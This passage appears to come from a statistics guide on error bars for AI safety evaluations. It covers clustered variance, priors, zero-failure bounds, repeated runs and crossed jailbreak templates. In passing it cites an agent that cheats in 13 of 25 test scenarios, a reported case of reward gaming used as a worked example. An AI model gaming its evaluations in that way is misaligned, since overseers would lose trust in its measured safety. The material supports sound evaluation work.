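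The corrected variance is still a noisy estimate when it comes from only a few topics. Using a t multiplier instead of the usual 1.96 accounts for that noise. The table below assumes equal-sized topics whose observed rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, as in the running example. The second column gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval without either correction.

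| Topics | Uncorrected coverage | t multiplier | Half-width with both corrections (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.7 | 96 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 | 27 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 13 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 | 3.0 |

Under these assumptions, the two corrections bring coverage to exactly 95%. With two or three topics, the resulting interval is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it about new topics.

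Failures are usually concentrated in a few clusters, which makes having few clusters a bigger problem. In the running example, three of the 20 topics account for 23 of the 50 harmful replies. An evaluator who picked five of the 20 topics at random would miss all three about 40% of the time. In those cases, the evaluator would probably get a rate that was too low and an error bar that was too short, because the other 17 topics have an average rate of 6.4% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

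Maximum likelihood underestimates σ, the spread in the logistic model, for similar reasons. It measures the topics' shifts from a centre fitted to the same topics, and the estimate of σ² has a skewed distribution, so most estimates fall below the mean estimate. Even with very large topics, the median estimate of σ² is about 67% of the true value with five topics and 92% with 20. Restricted maximum likelihood is a standard remedy for the first problem in linear mixed models, but lme4 doesn't offer it for logistic models.

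### Corrections and how well they work

J/(J − 1) is the right factor only when topics are the same size. For topics of different sizes, a correction called CR2 divides each topic's squared total by 1 − mⱼ/n, where mⱼ/n is the topic's share of all the prompts. CR2 also has its own degrees of freedom, which fall when a few large topics dominate. If ten topics had 5 prompts each and ten had 45, the degrees of freedom would be about 11 instead of 19, and the multiplier would rise from 2.09 to 2.20.

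The wild cluster bootstrap tests one possible value of the true rate at a time. It measures residuals from that value, randomly flips the signs of whole topics, and checks how often the flipped data look as extreme as the real data. The interval contains every value that passes the test. With five topics there are only 32 patterns of signs, in mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6%. No value can fail at the 5% level, and the interval runs from 0% to 100%. (Versions with more varied random multipliers avoid this.)

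Both methods improve on the plain formula but still depend on the clusters in the sample, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) points out. Qiu tested the plain cluster bootstrap on real results, including a small language model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, which has 250 templates built from 100 school maths questions. Each template generates many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from 50, 20 or ten templates. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. The naive interval contained it 92%, 69% and 51% of the time, respectively.

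The 85% coverage is below the 90% in the table, likely because of how the bootstrap resampled the data. Qiu kept a fixed mix of three difficulty levels, so ten templates were split four, three and three. If the bootstrap resampled within levels, as the description suggests, the standard error would be about 84% of its proper size, and normal theory would then predict 85% coverage.

The other test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, with published results for 129 AI systems. For samples of 40 tasks, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, a bootstrap round can produce only three different scores, and an interval from the lowest to the highest contains the true score only if one repository's score is below it and the other's is above. With one repository,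 every round is identical, so the interval has no width, while the naive interval still covered the true score 83% of the time. The naive interval is therefore better than the cluster bootstrap when there are only one or two clusters, though neither is adequate.

Qiu borrows ρ, the correlation between results in a cluster, from other data. For GSM-Symbolic, results on 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten variants per template, multiplying the naive standard error of 3.4 points by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, gives 9.4 points, close to the actual spread of 9.2. Coverage with ten templates rose to 93%. On SWE-bench, ρ came from ten other AI systems, and coverage was 94% to 95% even with a single repository.

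These results are good, but a borrowed ρ describes a typical system, and ρ varies between systems. Across the SWE-bench systems it ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073, which gives design effects from 1.1 to 2.4 with 20 tasks per repository. The method also did worse when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates. In safety work, ρ also tends to fall as the failure rate falls, so a value from an older, less safe model will often be too high for a newer one. This makes the interval too wide, which is a safer error than making it too narrow.

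### Bayesian intervals for small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested clustered standard errors on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.) They drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 datasets for each rate and size, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. In the small datasets, neither the naive nor the clustered interval had the right coverage. Only the interval from a Bayesian beta-binomial model came close to the right coverage at every size.

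The test put the clustered formula at a disadvantage. Bowyer and colleagues used a version with neither the J/(J − 1) correction nor a t multiplier, and their simulated clusters were very strongly correlated. Each dataset had a parameter d, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and ρ was 1/(d + 1), which averages 0.60. The Bayesian model also used the same distribution for d as its prior, which gave it an advantage. The Bayesian intervals still did well with other distributions for the true success rate, but the paper reports no test with weaker clustering. Survey statisticians have several non-Bayesian methods for such data, including the Wilson interval with an effective sample size, which did well in Anglin's simulations with 20 clusters, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of none that is readily available.

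Arawjo's evalstats, released in September 2026, doesn't settle the question, because Arawjo leaves validation of its Wilson intervals for repeated runs to future work and the main simulations cover independent items. In those simulations, nearly all the bootstrap intervals were too narrow when there were fewer than 100 items. A cluster bootstrap has only as many independent units as there are clusters, so the same caution should apply to its use on most safety benchmarks.

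### When the estimated variance is zero

A mixed model can also give an estimate of zero for the variance between clusters, which statisticians call a singular fit. This happens when the topics' observed rates vary no more than chance would predict, which is common with few topics even if their true rates differ. The table gives the approximate probability that the ANOVA estimate is zero with 25 prompts per topic. Maximum likelihood produces zeros slightly more often.

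| True ρ | Design effect | 5 topics | 10 topics | 20 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59% | 56% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.09 | 3.2 | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |

The zero variance mentioned earlier, which Mandujano Reyes got from simulated data, was a singular fit of a linear mixed model in the first version of the 250-cluster experiment. The final version had 30 simulated datasets in each of three settings. The ratio of clustered to naive standard errors varied moderately between datasets, from 1.24 to 1.50 in the first setting and from 1.91 to 2.40 in the last.

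Chance would almost never produce a zero estimate in those final settings. With 250 clusters of about 12 questions, the probability of a zero estimate drops below 5% once ρ exceeds roughly 0.014. Either the first version had much weaker clustering, as Mandujano Reyes's description suggests, or something else must have been wrong with the fit. If weak clustering was the cause, the zero estimate did little harm, because a ρ of 0.014 in clusters of that size gives a design effect of only 1.15.

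An estimated ρ of zero is much less reassuring when it comes from five topics than from 20. If the variation between five topics with 25 prompts each exactly matches what chance predicts, the estimate is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper limit for ρ is about 0.16, which gives a design effect of 4.7. With 20 topics, the limit is 0.034 and the design effect is 1.8. An evaluator who gets a singular fit should not report the model's naive interval. It is safer to use this upper limit or a ρ from similar evaluations. lme4 normally prints a message about singular fits, but it is easy to miss when a script fits hundreds of models.

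### How much a prior decides

A Bayesian model avoids an estimate of exactly zero because it averages over all plausible values of σ, but with few clusters the prior largely determines which values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES, AISI's Bayesian framework, around hierarchical models like the random-intercept model, with more levels where needed. The user specifies a model and its priors, draws samples by MCMC and checks that separate chains of samples agree. The user then compares competing models on WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data.

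Their first case has one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two domains. The model's estimated success rate was 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. In log-odds these rates are −0.12 and 1.66, which differ by 1.78 and have a standard deviation of 1.26. The prior for the standard deviation between domains is HalfNormal(0.1), the distribution of the absolute value of a normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so it puts about 95% of its probability below 0.2. If the standard deviation between domains were 0.1, two domains with success rates near 50% would typically differ by three or four percentage points, but these two differ by 37.

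The pull of the prior is easy to calculate, because the thousands of answers pin down both rates almost exactly. With a flat prior for the centre, two domains with a gap of D give a posterior density for σ proportional to

(1/σ) × e^(−D²/(4σ²)) × e^(−σ²/(2s²)),

where s is the scale of the half-normal prior. The next table shows where this density peaks for D = 1.78.

| Prior for the spread | Most probable σ |
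|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.35 |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 0.72 |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.92 |
| HalfNormal(2) | 1.10 |
| Flat | 1.26 |

The published prior therefore cuts the spread, σ, from its sample value of 1.26 to 0.35. This barely changes the two domain estimates, because each has so much data, but it matters for the average over a wider range of domains. A rough 95% interval for the centre of that range runs from 57% to 78% with σ fixed at 0.35, and from 27% to 92% with σ fixed at 1.26.

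Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because they are stated openly and can be criticised. They recommend mildly informative priors and suggest simulating from the prior first to check whether its predictions make sense. HalfNormal(0.1) fails that check here because it would produce a gap as large as 1.78 less than once in a million draws.

The same HalfNormal(0.1) prior would distort the running example more, because each topic has only 25 prompts. The earlier test left little doubt that these topics differ, and maximum likelihood put σ at 0.99. With this prior, the posterior for σ would peak at zero and average about 0.14. The design effect would drop from 3.2 to about 1.04, making the interval almost as narrow as the naive one. A scale of 1 is a more sensible starting point for safety topics, whose rates can easily range from 1% to 35%.

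AISI presents HiBayES as reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. That is plausible when there are many small clusters, because the model estimates each cluster's rate partly from the others' data. But two domains provide little information about how much domains vary, whatever model is used. With only two, reporting each domain's rate separately is usually more informative than estimating an average over a hypothetical population of domains.

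### No failures in 500 prompts

Suppose a safer model is tested on the same 20 topics and gives no harmful reply to any of the 500 prompts. The Wald interval is 0% to 0%. Every residual is zero, so the robust and bootstrap standard errors are also zero. The ANOVA estimate of ρ becomes 0/0. With no failures, the data contain no information about whether failures would cluster.

What the evaluator can still calculate is an upper bound. For n independent results, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate at which a run of n results without a failure would have a probability of only 5%:

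(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With n = 500, the bound is 0.6%. Adjusting it for clustering requires an assumption about how failures would be distributed, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumption about the topics | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 500 results are independent | 0.6% |
| Log-odds vary as before (σ = 0.99) | 0.7% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.09 | 1.2% |
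| Effective sample size of 158 (ρ = 0.09) | 1.9% |
| Beta-binomial with the priors of Bowyer and colleagues | about 8% |
| Each topic always fails or never fails | 14% |

The second and fourth rows both carry over a value from the earlier model, but they differ by a factor of nearly three. If σ stays at 0.99, ρ shrinks as the average rate falls, so clustering has little effect. For ρ to stay at 0.09 at a rate of 1.9%, σ would have to rise to about 1.6, meaning that the safer model's remaining failures are concentrated in fewer topics. That could happen if safety training fixed most topics and missed one. A test with no failures gives no evidence about which of the two values carries over.

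The last row needs no assumption about how results within a topic are related. If a topic's true rate is p, the chance of no failure in 25 prompts is (1 − p)²⁵, which is at most 1 − p. The chance that a random topic shows no failure is therefore at most 1 − P, where P is the average rate across topics, and the chance that 20 independent topics all show none is at most (1 − P)²⁰. The bound of 14% is therefore valid for topics drawn independently from the target population, however many prompts each one has. An agent that never cheated in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios would have a bound of 11% if the scenarios were independent, or 24% if only the 11 environments were. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 topics with no failures.

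An evaluator should report the first and last rows together, since they are the limits of what can be concluded from the test. A figure in between is reasonable if the evaluator states its source, for example a ρ measured on an earlier model that failed more often.

### The Korn-Graubard interval and a handful of failures

With a few failures, the standard tool in survey statistics is the interval proposed by Graubard and Korn, usually called the Korn-Graubard interval. It turns the estimated variance into an effective sample size and then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula:

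1. Estimate the variance of p̂ with a method that allows for clusters, such as the robust formula.
2. Compute the effective sample size n* = p̂(1 − p̂)/Var(p̂).
3. Multiply n* by the square of the ratio of two t multipliers, one with n − 1 degrees of freedom and one with the degrees of freedom of the clusters.
4. Put n* and the adjusted count x* = n*p̂ into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which accepts fractions when written with the beta distribution.

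The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x* and n* − x* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x* + 1 and n* − x*. In the original running example, n* is about 139 after the adjustment and x* is 13.9, so the interval runs from 5.6% to 16.2%. This is slightly wider than the Wilson interval from the same figures, which runs from 6.0% to 16.1%.

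The method doesn't work for a test without failures, because step 2 becomes 0/0 and the evaluator has to supply a design effect. It is also fragile when there are only two or three failures. With two failures in 500, the robust formula gives a design effect of 2.0 if both fall on the same topic and 0.95 if they fall on different topics, so the whole correction depends on a single pair of results. Even with seven failures scattered at random over the 20 topics, only one pair would be expected to share a topic. With fewer than seven failures, an assumed ρ is more trustworthy than an estimated one, and the evaluator should raise a design effect below 1 to 1.

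### Tasks that always pass or always fail

The third case in HiBayES uses GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether more reasoning effort improved the results of four models. They ran about ten attempts per task in each configuration, for a total of 11,650. For most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

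Luettgau and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial model, in which success rates vary around the predicted rate, and compared it with an ordinary binomial model. The beta-binomial model had the better WAIC, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. In a summary for AISI's website, they write that the framework "effectively handled" tasks that were always or never solved.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the beta distribution than it seems. The binomial model's formula includes a normally distributed intercept for each task, although the paper describes the model as having no separate success rate for each task. The main difference is that this intercept is the same for every AI model and level of effort, while the beta-binomial formula gives each combination of AI model, task and effort its own rate. The beta-binomial model can therefore represent a task that one AI model always solves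 and another never does, and it might have performed better for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use a logistic model with a second normal random effect for each combination. The HalfNormal(0.5) prior is unlikely to explain the result, because with 165 tasks it would lower a spread of 3 only to about 2.8.

A normal random intercept fits all-or-nothing data badly, because a normal distribution peaks in the middle, where these data have almost no tasks. The model can place many tasks near 0% and many near 100% only if σ is very large. If the middle task has a success rate of 50%, a σ of 5 still leaves 34% of tasks between 10% and 90%, and reducing that share to 5% takes a σ of about 35. If every task is all-or-nothing, the likelihood keeps rising as σ grows, and the software stops at an arbitrary large value. The Laplace approximation is also least accurate here, as the toenail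 data showed.

The estimated average rate can converge even when β₀ and σ both diverge, because it approaches Φ(β₀/σ) as σ grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. But the separate standard errors of β₀ and σ are meaningless, and so is the estimated rate for the middle task. The beta-binomial model works better for all-or-nothing clusters because a beta distribution can be U-shaped, with most tasks near 0% or 100%.

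A model might refuse everything on 15 topics and comply half the time on the other five. A beta distribution fits these compliance rates poorly because it can't have one peak at zero and another at 50%. A normal distribution wide enough to include the first 15 topics would also predict compliance rates far above 50% on some topics. A mixture of two groups of topics describes the pattern more naturally, although 20 topics are few for estimating one.

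An evaluator who wants only the overall percentage can avoid these choices by treating each task as a single result. The earlier agent always cheats in 13 of 25 scenarios and never in the other 12, with 40 runs of each. The naive Wilson interval, based on 520 cheats in 1,000 runs, is 49% to 55%. Counting each scenario once, as 13 out of 25, widens the interval to 33% to 70%.

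## Clusters by topic: repeated runs, nested levels and fixed or sampled topics

Counting each scenario once is right when all its runs give the same result, but runs usually agree only partly. The prompts or scenarios also belong to topics, so two results can share only a topic or both a topic and a prompt. An evaluator who separates these levels can work out whether to spend extra money on more runs, prompts or topics. The size of the error bar also depends on whether the topics are a sample from a larger set, and fitting a model can't show whether they are.

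### Runs within prompts within topics

The random-intercept model needs one more random effect. For run k of prompt i on topic j, it becomes

yᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ), log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where bⱼ is the topic's shift and cᵢⱼ is the prompt's own shift around its topic. Both follow normal distributions, each with its own variance. In lme4, the random part of the formula is `(1 | topic/prompt)`. This limits lme4 to the Laplace approximation, so with only two or three runs per prompt, its estimate of the variance between prompts needs checking in other software.

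For planning, it is easier to work with percentages than with log-odds. The variance of a single result splits into three parts:

P(1 − P) = τ² + κ² + ω.

Here τ² is the variance of the topics' true rates, as before, and κ² is the variance of the prompts' true rates within a topic. The last part, ω, is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), the randomness that remains when the same prompt runs again. With J topics, m prompts per topic and R runs per prompt, the variance of the overall rate is

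Var(p̂) = τ²/J + κ²/(Jm) + ω/(JmR).

Extra runs shrink only the last term. Extra prompts shrink the last two, and extra topics shrink all three.

κ² and ω can't be estimated separately from one run per prompt, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks graded by language models, runs each prompt three times. The running example has one run of each of its 500 prompts, and the analysis of variance gives τ² = 0.0082 and κ² + ω = 0.0823. Suppose the evaluator runs every prompt a second time and 22 of the 500 give a different result. Half the share of prompts that disagree is an estimate of ω, which gives 0.022 and leaves about 0.060 for κ².

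The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for the original design and for three ways of doubling the number of results. Each of the last three columns is for a different target.

| Design | Results | New topics | Same topics, new prompts | Same prompts, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 topics, 25 prompts, 1 run | 500 | 2.40 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 20 topics, 25 prompts, 2 runs | 1,000 | 2.36 | 1.19 | 0.47 |
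| 20 topics, 50 prompts, 1 run | 1,000 | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 40 topics, 25 prompts, 1 run | 1,000 | 1.70 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

If the result is meant to hold for new topics, running every prompt a second time barely improves precision. Even unlimited runs would only lower the standard error from 2.40 to 2.31 points.

An evaluator who only wants the figure for new topics doesn't need to estimate the three parts separately, because Miller's cluster-robust formula, with each topic as a cluster, includes all three.

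### How much repeated runs can help

Miller works out the benefit of repeats for questions whose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no topics. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Running each question K times multiplies the variance of the score by

(1 + 2/K)/3.

Two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

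Even that limit is optimistic for most tests, because it assumes an even spread of pass rates, and most tests have more questions near 0% or 100% than near 50%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. For the median model, unlimited repeats would cut the variance by only about a quarter, which would narrow the confidence interval by 14%.

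These figures come from a low sampling temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested the effect of raising it by running 876 harmful prompts on four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the highest tested, 13% to 24% did, so at least three-quarters of the prompts still got the same label every time.

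Larsen's conclusion that single runs are not enough for a reliable safety assessment holds for a verdict on one prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single run matched the verdict from many runs only 90% of the time. But an overall rate averages over hundreds of prompts, which cancels many of these errors.

Agents can be less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, the test of AI assistants, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. If an agent's rare safety failures also had a correlation of 0.30 between runs, and topics made no difference, repeated runs could remove up to 70% of the variance.

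Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, it is still best to use as many different questions as possible. But they also give a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if all the runs were independent. They ran 50 questions from another test, FRAMES, 64 times each. With a correlation of 0.6, that formula would give a standard error about six times too small for judging performance on new questions.

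Their advice to prefer new questions assumes that a new question costs nothing to write. Zhou and colleagues include the cost, and in the notation used here the best number of runs per prompt is

R* = √[(ω/κ²) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a run)].

In the running example, ω/κ² is about 0.37. If an expert-written prompt costs 100 times as much as a run, the evaluator should run each prompt about six times. If a prompt costs only four times as much as a run, one run per prompt is enough, except in a small pilot that repeats runs to estimate ω.

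Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated runs. In the example with evenly spread success rates, the model would then answer each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. The variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs would not reduce it. The test would also measure the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

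### When the list of topics is complete

Suppose the 20 topics in the running example are every harm that the evaluator cares about, perhaps because a policy lists exactly those 20. Another evaluation under the same policy would use the same topics with different prompts, so differences between topics add no uncertainty. The term τ²/J drops out, and the standard error comes from the variation within topics:

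SE² = (1/J²) Σⱼ p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/(m − 1).

This gives a standard error of 1.28 points, compared with 1.34 for the naive formula and 2.40 for sampled topics. The 95% interval runs from 7.5% to 12.5%. The naive interval, 7.4% to 12.6%, is slightly too wide because it allows for random variation in the number of prompts per topic, which is fixed here at 25. The naive interval would be right if the evaluator had drawn 500 prompts at random from a single pool covering all 20 topics.

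Strong agreement within topics therefore doesn't by itself justify widening an interval. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) make this argument for economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*. In their framework, standard errors need adjusting for clustering only if the researchers sampled whole clusters from a larger population or assigned a treatment to whole clusters. A single failure rate involves no treatment, so only the sampling matters.

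They also argue that clustering as a precaution can do harm, contrary to the common view. Using census data on 2.6 million Americans, they estimated how much more people with some college education earn. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269, even though the data included every state. Their own correction gave 0.0035.

The sample can't show which case applies. Abadie and colleagues point out that the data contain information about how much clusters differ, but none about what share of all clusters they include. That has to come from knowledge of how the researchers collected the data. If the evaluator does know the share, q, survey sampling offers an intermediate answer for topics drawn at random:

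Var(p̂) = (1 − q)τ²/J + κ²/(Jm) + ω/(JmR).

The standard error is 1.93 points if the 20 topics were sampled at random from 40 relevant ones, and 1.57 points if they were sampled at random from 25.

### Whether harm categories are a sample of anything

Benchmark writers rarely draw harm categories at random. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) built its 11 categories by combining existing lists, to cover every type of harm discussed in the literature. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, classifies unsafe behaviour by 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm, and uses this scheme to control what its test cases cover. Both sets of categories are closer to a census than a sample. Larsen assigned categories after the fact by searching prompts for keywords, and a third of the 876 prompts matched none of the specific categories.

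Some analysts treat such categories as fixed. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biological research prompts, gives each subdomain its own term in a logistic regression and clusters the standard errors by prompt. The standard errors therefore measure uncertainty about new prompts in the same subdomains. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) treats the four broad domains of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as fixed and the subjects within each domain as draws from a larger set.

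Lin and colleagues justify this with exchangeability, a weaker condition than random sampling. Results are exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change their joint probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from an unknown distribution. An evaluator could therefore use the random-intercept model without having drawn the topics at random, provided they had no idea beforehand which topics would have worse results and no reason to think that unlisted harms differ from listed ones.

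This is the best defence of treating hand-picked topics as random, but safety topics often meet neither condition. Evaluators usually have some idea which topics a model will refuse. Developers also know the published categories and probably train hardest on them, so harms missing from every list may have higher failure rates. In that case, even the wider interval would be centred too low.

Hand-picked categories are therefore not a random sample of topics. The interval for sampled topics can still be useful if the evaluator states that it assumes other harms resemble the listed ones. A careful report on the running example would give intervals of 7.5% to 12.5% for the listed topics and 5.0% to 15.0% for similar but unlisted ones, along with the rate for each topic.

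Another check is to change the list of topics and recompute the rate. In the running example, leaving out the worst topic lowers the rate from 10% to 8.4%, and leaving out one with no harmful replies raises it to 10.5%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how the result changes under alternatives to fixed choices such as the temperature or scoring method, because more data under one setting can't average out the effect of choosing that setting.

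### NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report centred on the choice of target. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions similar to them. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

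The agency's summary, NIST's *New Report*, compares interval widths on GPQA-Diamond. The estimates themselves are similar whichever method is used.

| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the standard deviation of results divided by √n | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average over repeated runs, without a regression | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
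| GLMM | Not shown | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

Some pairs of AI models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The GLMM's extra precision depends on the GLMM being well specified. In the running example, the logistic model did not narrow the interval, but that example has only one AI model. NIST had 22 AI models answering the same questions, which gives a GLMM much more information about how hard each question is.

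Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's five runs of 99 problems into 495 results and calculated a Wilson interval. For the median model, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99 problems.

NIST also uses the GLMM to compare two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question than on Formal Fallacies, but more between questions. These two differences go together when answers are either right or wrong, because an average of 83% fixes the total variance of a single result at 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so more variance between questions leaves less within them. Extra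 runs would therefore help more with Formal Fallacies than with the table task, which needs new questions.

Accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions is rarely the right target for a safety evaluation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) argues that ignoring uncertainty from the choice of questions is appropriate only when those exact questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are published or an important unsolved problem. Someone seeking help with a weapon won't use the benchmark's wording, so a safety evaluator should at least allow for new prompts.

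Generalized accuracy fits better, but it leaves open what counts as a similar question. NIST found with its statistical model that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 language models. A larger set of "similar" questions with a higher share of chemistry would therefore have a lower average accuracy, so defining the target requires choosing a mix of subjects.

### Averages over prompts and averages over topics

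With 25 prompts on every topic, the average over prompts equals the average over topics. The two can differ when some topics have more prompts than others. Suppose red-teamers wrote more prompts wherever they found a weakness, so that ten topics have 5 prompts each and a true failure rate of 5%, while ten others have 45 prompts each and a true rate of 15%. The average failure rate is then 14% over prompts and 10% over topics.

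A fitted model can give a third number. A linear random-intercept model, like GEE with a constant working correlation, gives large topics more weight than small ones, but less than in proportion to their size. At ρ = 0.09, its estimate would be about 12.1%, which is not the answer to either question. Adding more topics with the same two sizes and rates would not fix this. The logistic version has a similar problem, and its output contains no warning about it.

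Medical statisticians call this informative cluster size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, give an invented example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 over people but 3 over clusters. They show that a random-intercept model can give biased estimates of both averages. Their alternatives apply directly to evaluations, where the raw share of failures, with Miller's standard error, estimates the average over prompts, and a plain average of the topics' failure rates estimates the average over topics.

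The choice can change a conclusion in real data. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) reanalysed a trial with a yes-or-no outcome. To estimate the effect within clusters for the average participant, it used weighted cluster summaries, which gave an odds ratio of 1.83 (p = 0.03), and a mixed logistic model, which gave 1.54 (p = 0.07). Cluster size may not be the cause, because the paper's test for whether the effect differed between small and large clusters was not significant (p = 0.21). Such tests can easily miss a real difference when there are few clusters. But *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025), which develops several such tests, also notes that mixed models are unbiased and can be notably more precise when cluster size is not informative.

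Larsen's categories show how much weighting could matter in safety evaluations. The 112 copyright prompts had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%. They make up 13% of the 876 prompts, so they add 5.9 percentage points to an average over prompts. Weighting the 12 categories equally would reduce that to 3.8 points and raise the weight of the 15 self-harm prompts from under 2% to over 8%.

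*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to explain which kind of averaging they used. Neither kind is neutral. Prompt counts often reflect how easy a topic was to write about, and splitting one category into two doubles its influence on an average over categories. An evaluator with a fixed list can instead choose weights wⱼ that add up to 1, based on severity or expected use, and report Σwⱼp̂ⱼ with

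SE² = Σⱼ wⱼ² p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/(mⱼ − 1).

Giving small topics more weight usually reduces precision. In the example with 5 and 45 prompts per topic, the true standard error is 1.5 points for the average over prompts and 1.8 for the average over topics. The formula is also unreliable for very small topics. A topic with five prompts and a true failure rate of 5% has a 77% chance of showing no failures, in which case it adds nothing to the estimated standard error. Pooling the variance across similar small topics is safer, and writing more prompts for them is better.

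## Prompt templates, languages and graders that cross the items

Topics are simple clusters because each prompt usually belongs to just one. Wordings, languages and graders are harder to handle. An evaluator with five jailbreak templates normally puts every harmful request into all five, and may have three language models grade every reply. Requests, templates and graders are then crossed, so the statistical model needs a separate term for each.

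### A model with two kinds of cluster

Suppose I items each appear once in each of T templates. Any two of the IT results share an item, a template or neither. A random intercept for items allows for agreement between results that share an item, but it treats results that share a template as independent. The crossed model allows for both:

yᵢₜ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢₜ), log[pᵢₜ/(1 − pᵢₜ)] = β₀ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ.

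Here aᵢ is the item's shift in log-odds and bₜ is the template's. The interaction cᵢₜ is the extra shift for one item in one template, for example when a role-play wording works for fraud but not for weapons. Each term has its own normal distribution. In lme4, the random part is `(1 | item) + (1 | template)`, and an evaluator who has run each combination several times can add `(1 | item:template)`. With only one run per combination, the evaluator can't separate the interaction from the randomness of a single yes-or-no result.

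On the percentage scale, the variance of one result is σI² + σT² + σIT², where the last part includes both the interaction and chance. Two results that share an item have a covariance of σI², two that share a template have a covariance of σT², and two that share neither have none. There are IT(T − 1) ordered pairs of the first kind and IT(I − 1) of the second. Adding up all the variances and covariances and dividing by (IT)² gives

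Var(p̂) = σI²/I + σT²/T + σIT²/(IT).

Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but leaves σT²/T unchanged. If the rate varies across templates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error with five templates is at least 5/√5, or 2.2 points, however many items the evaluator adds.

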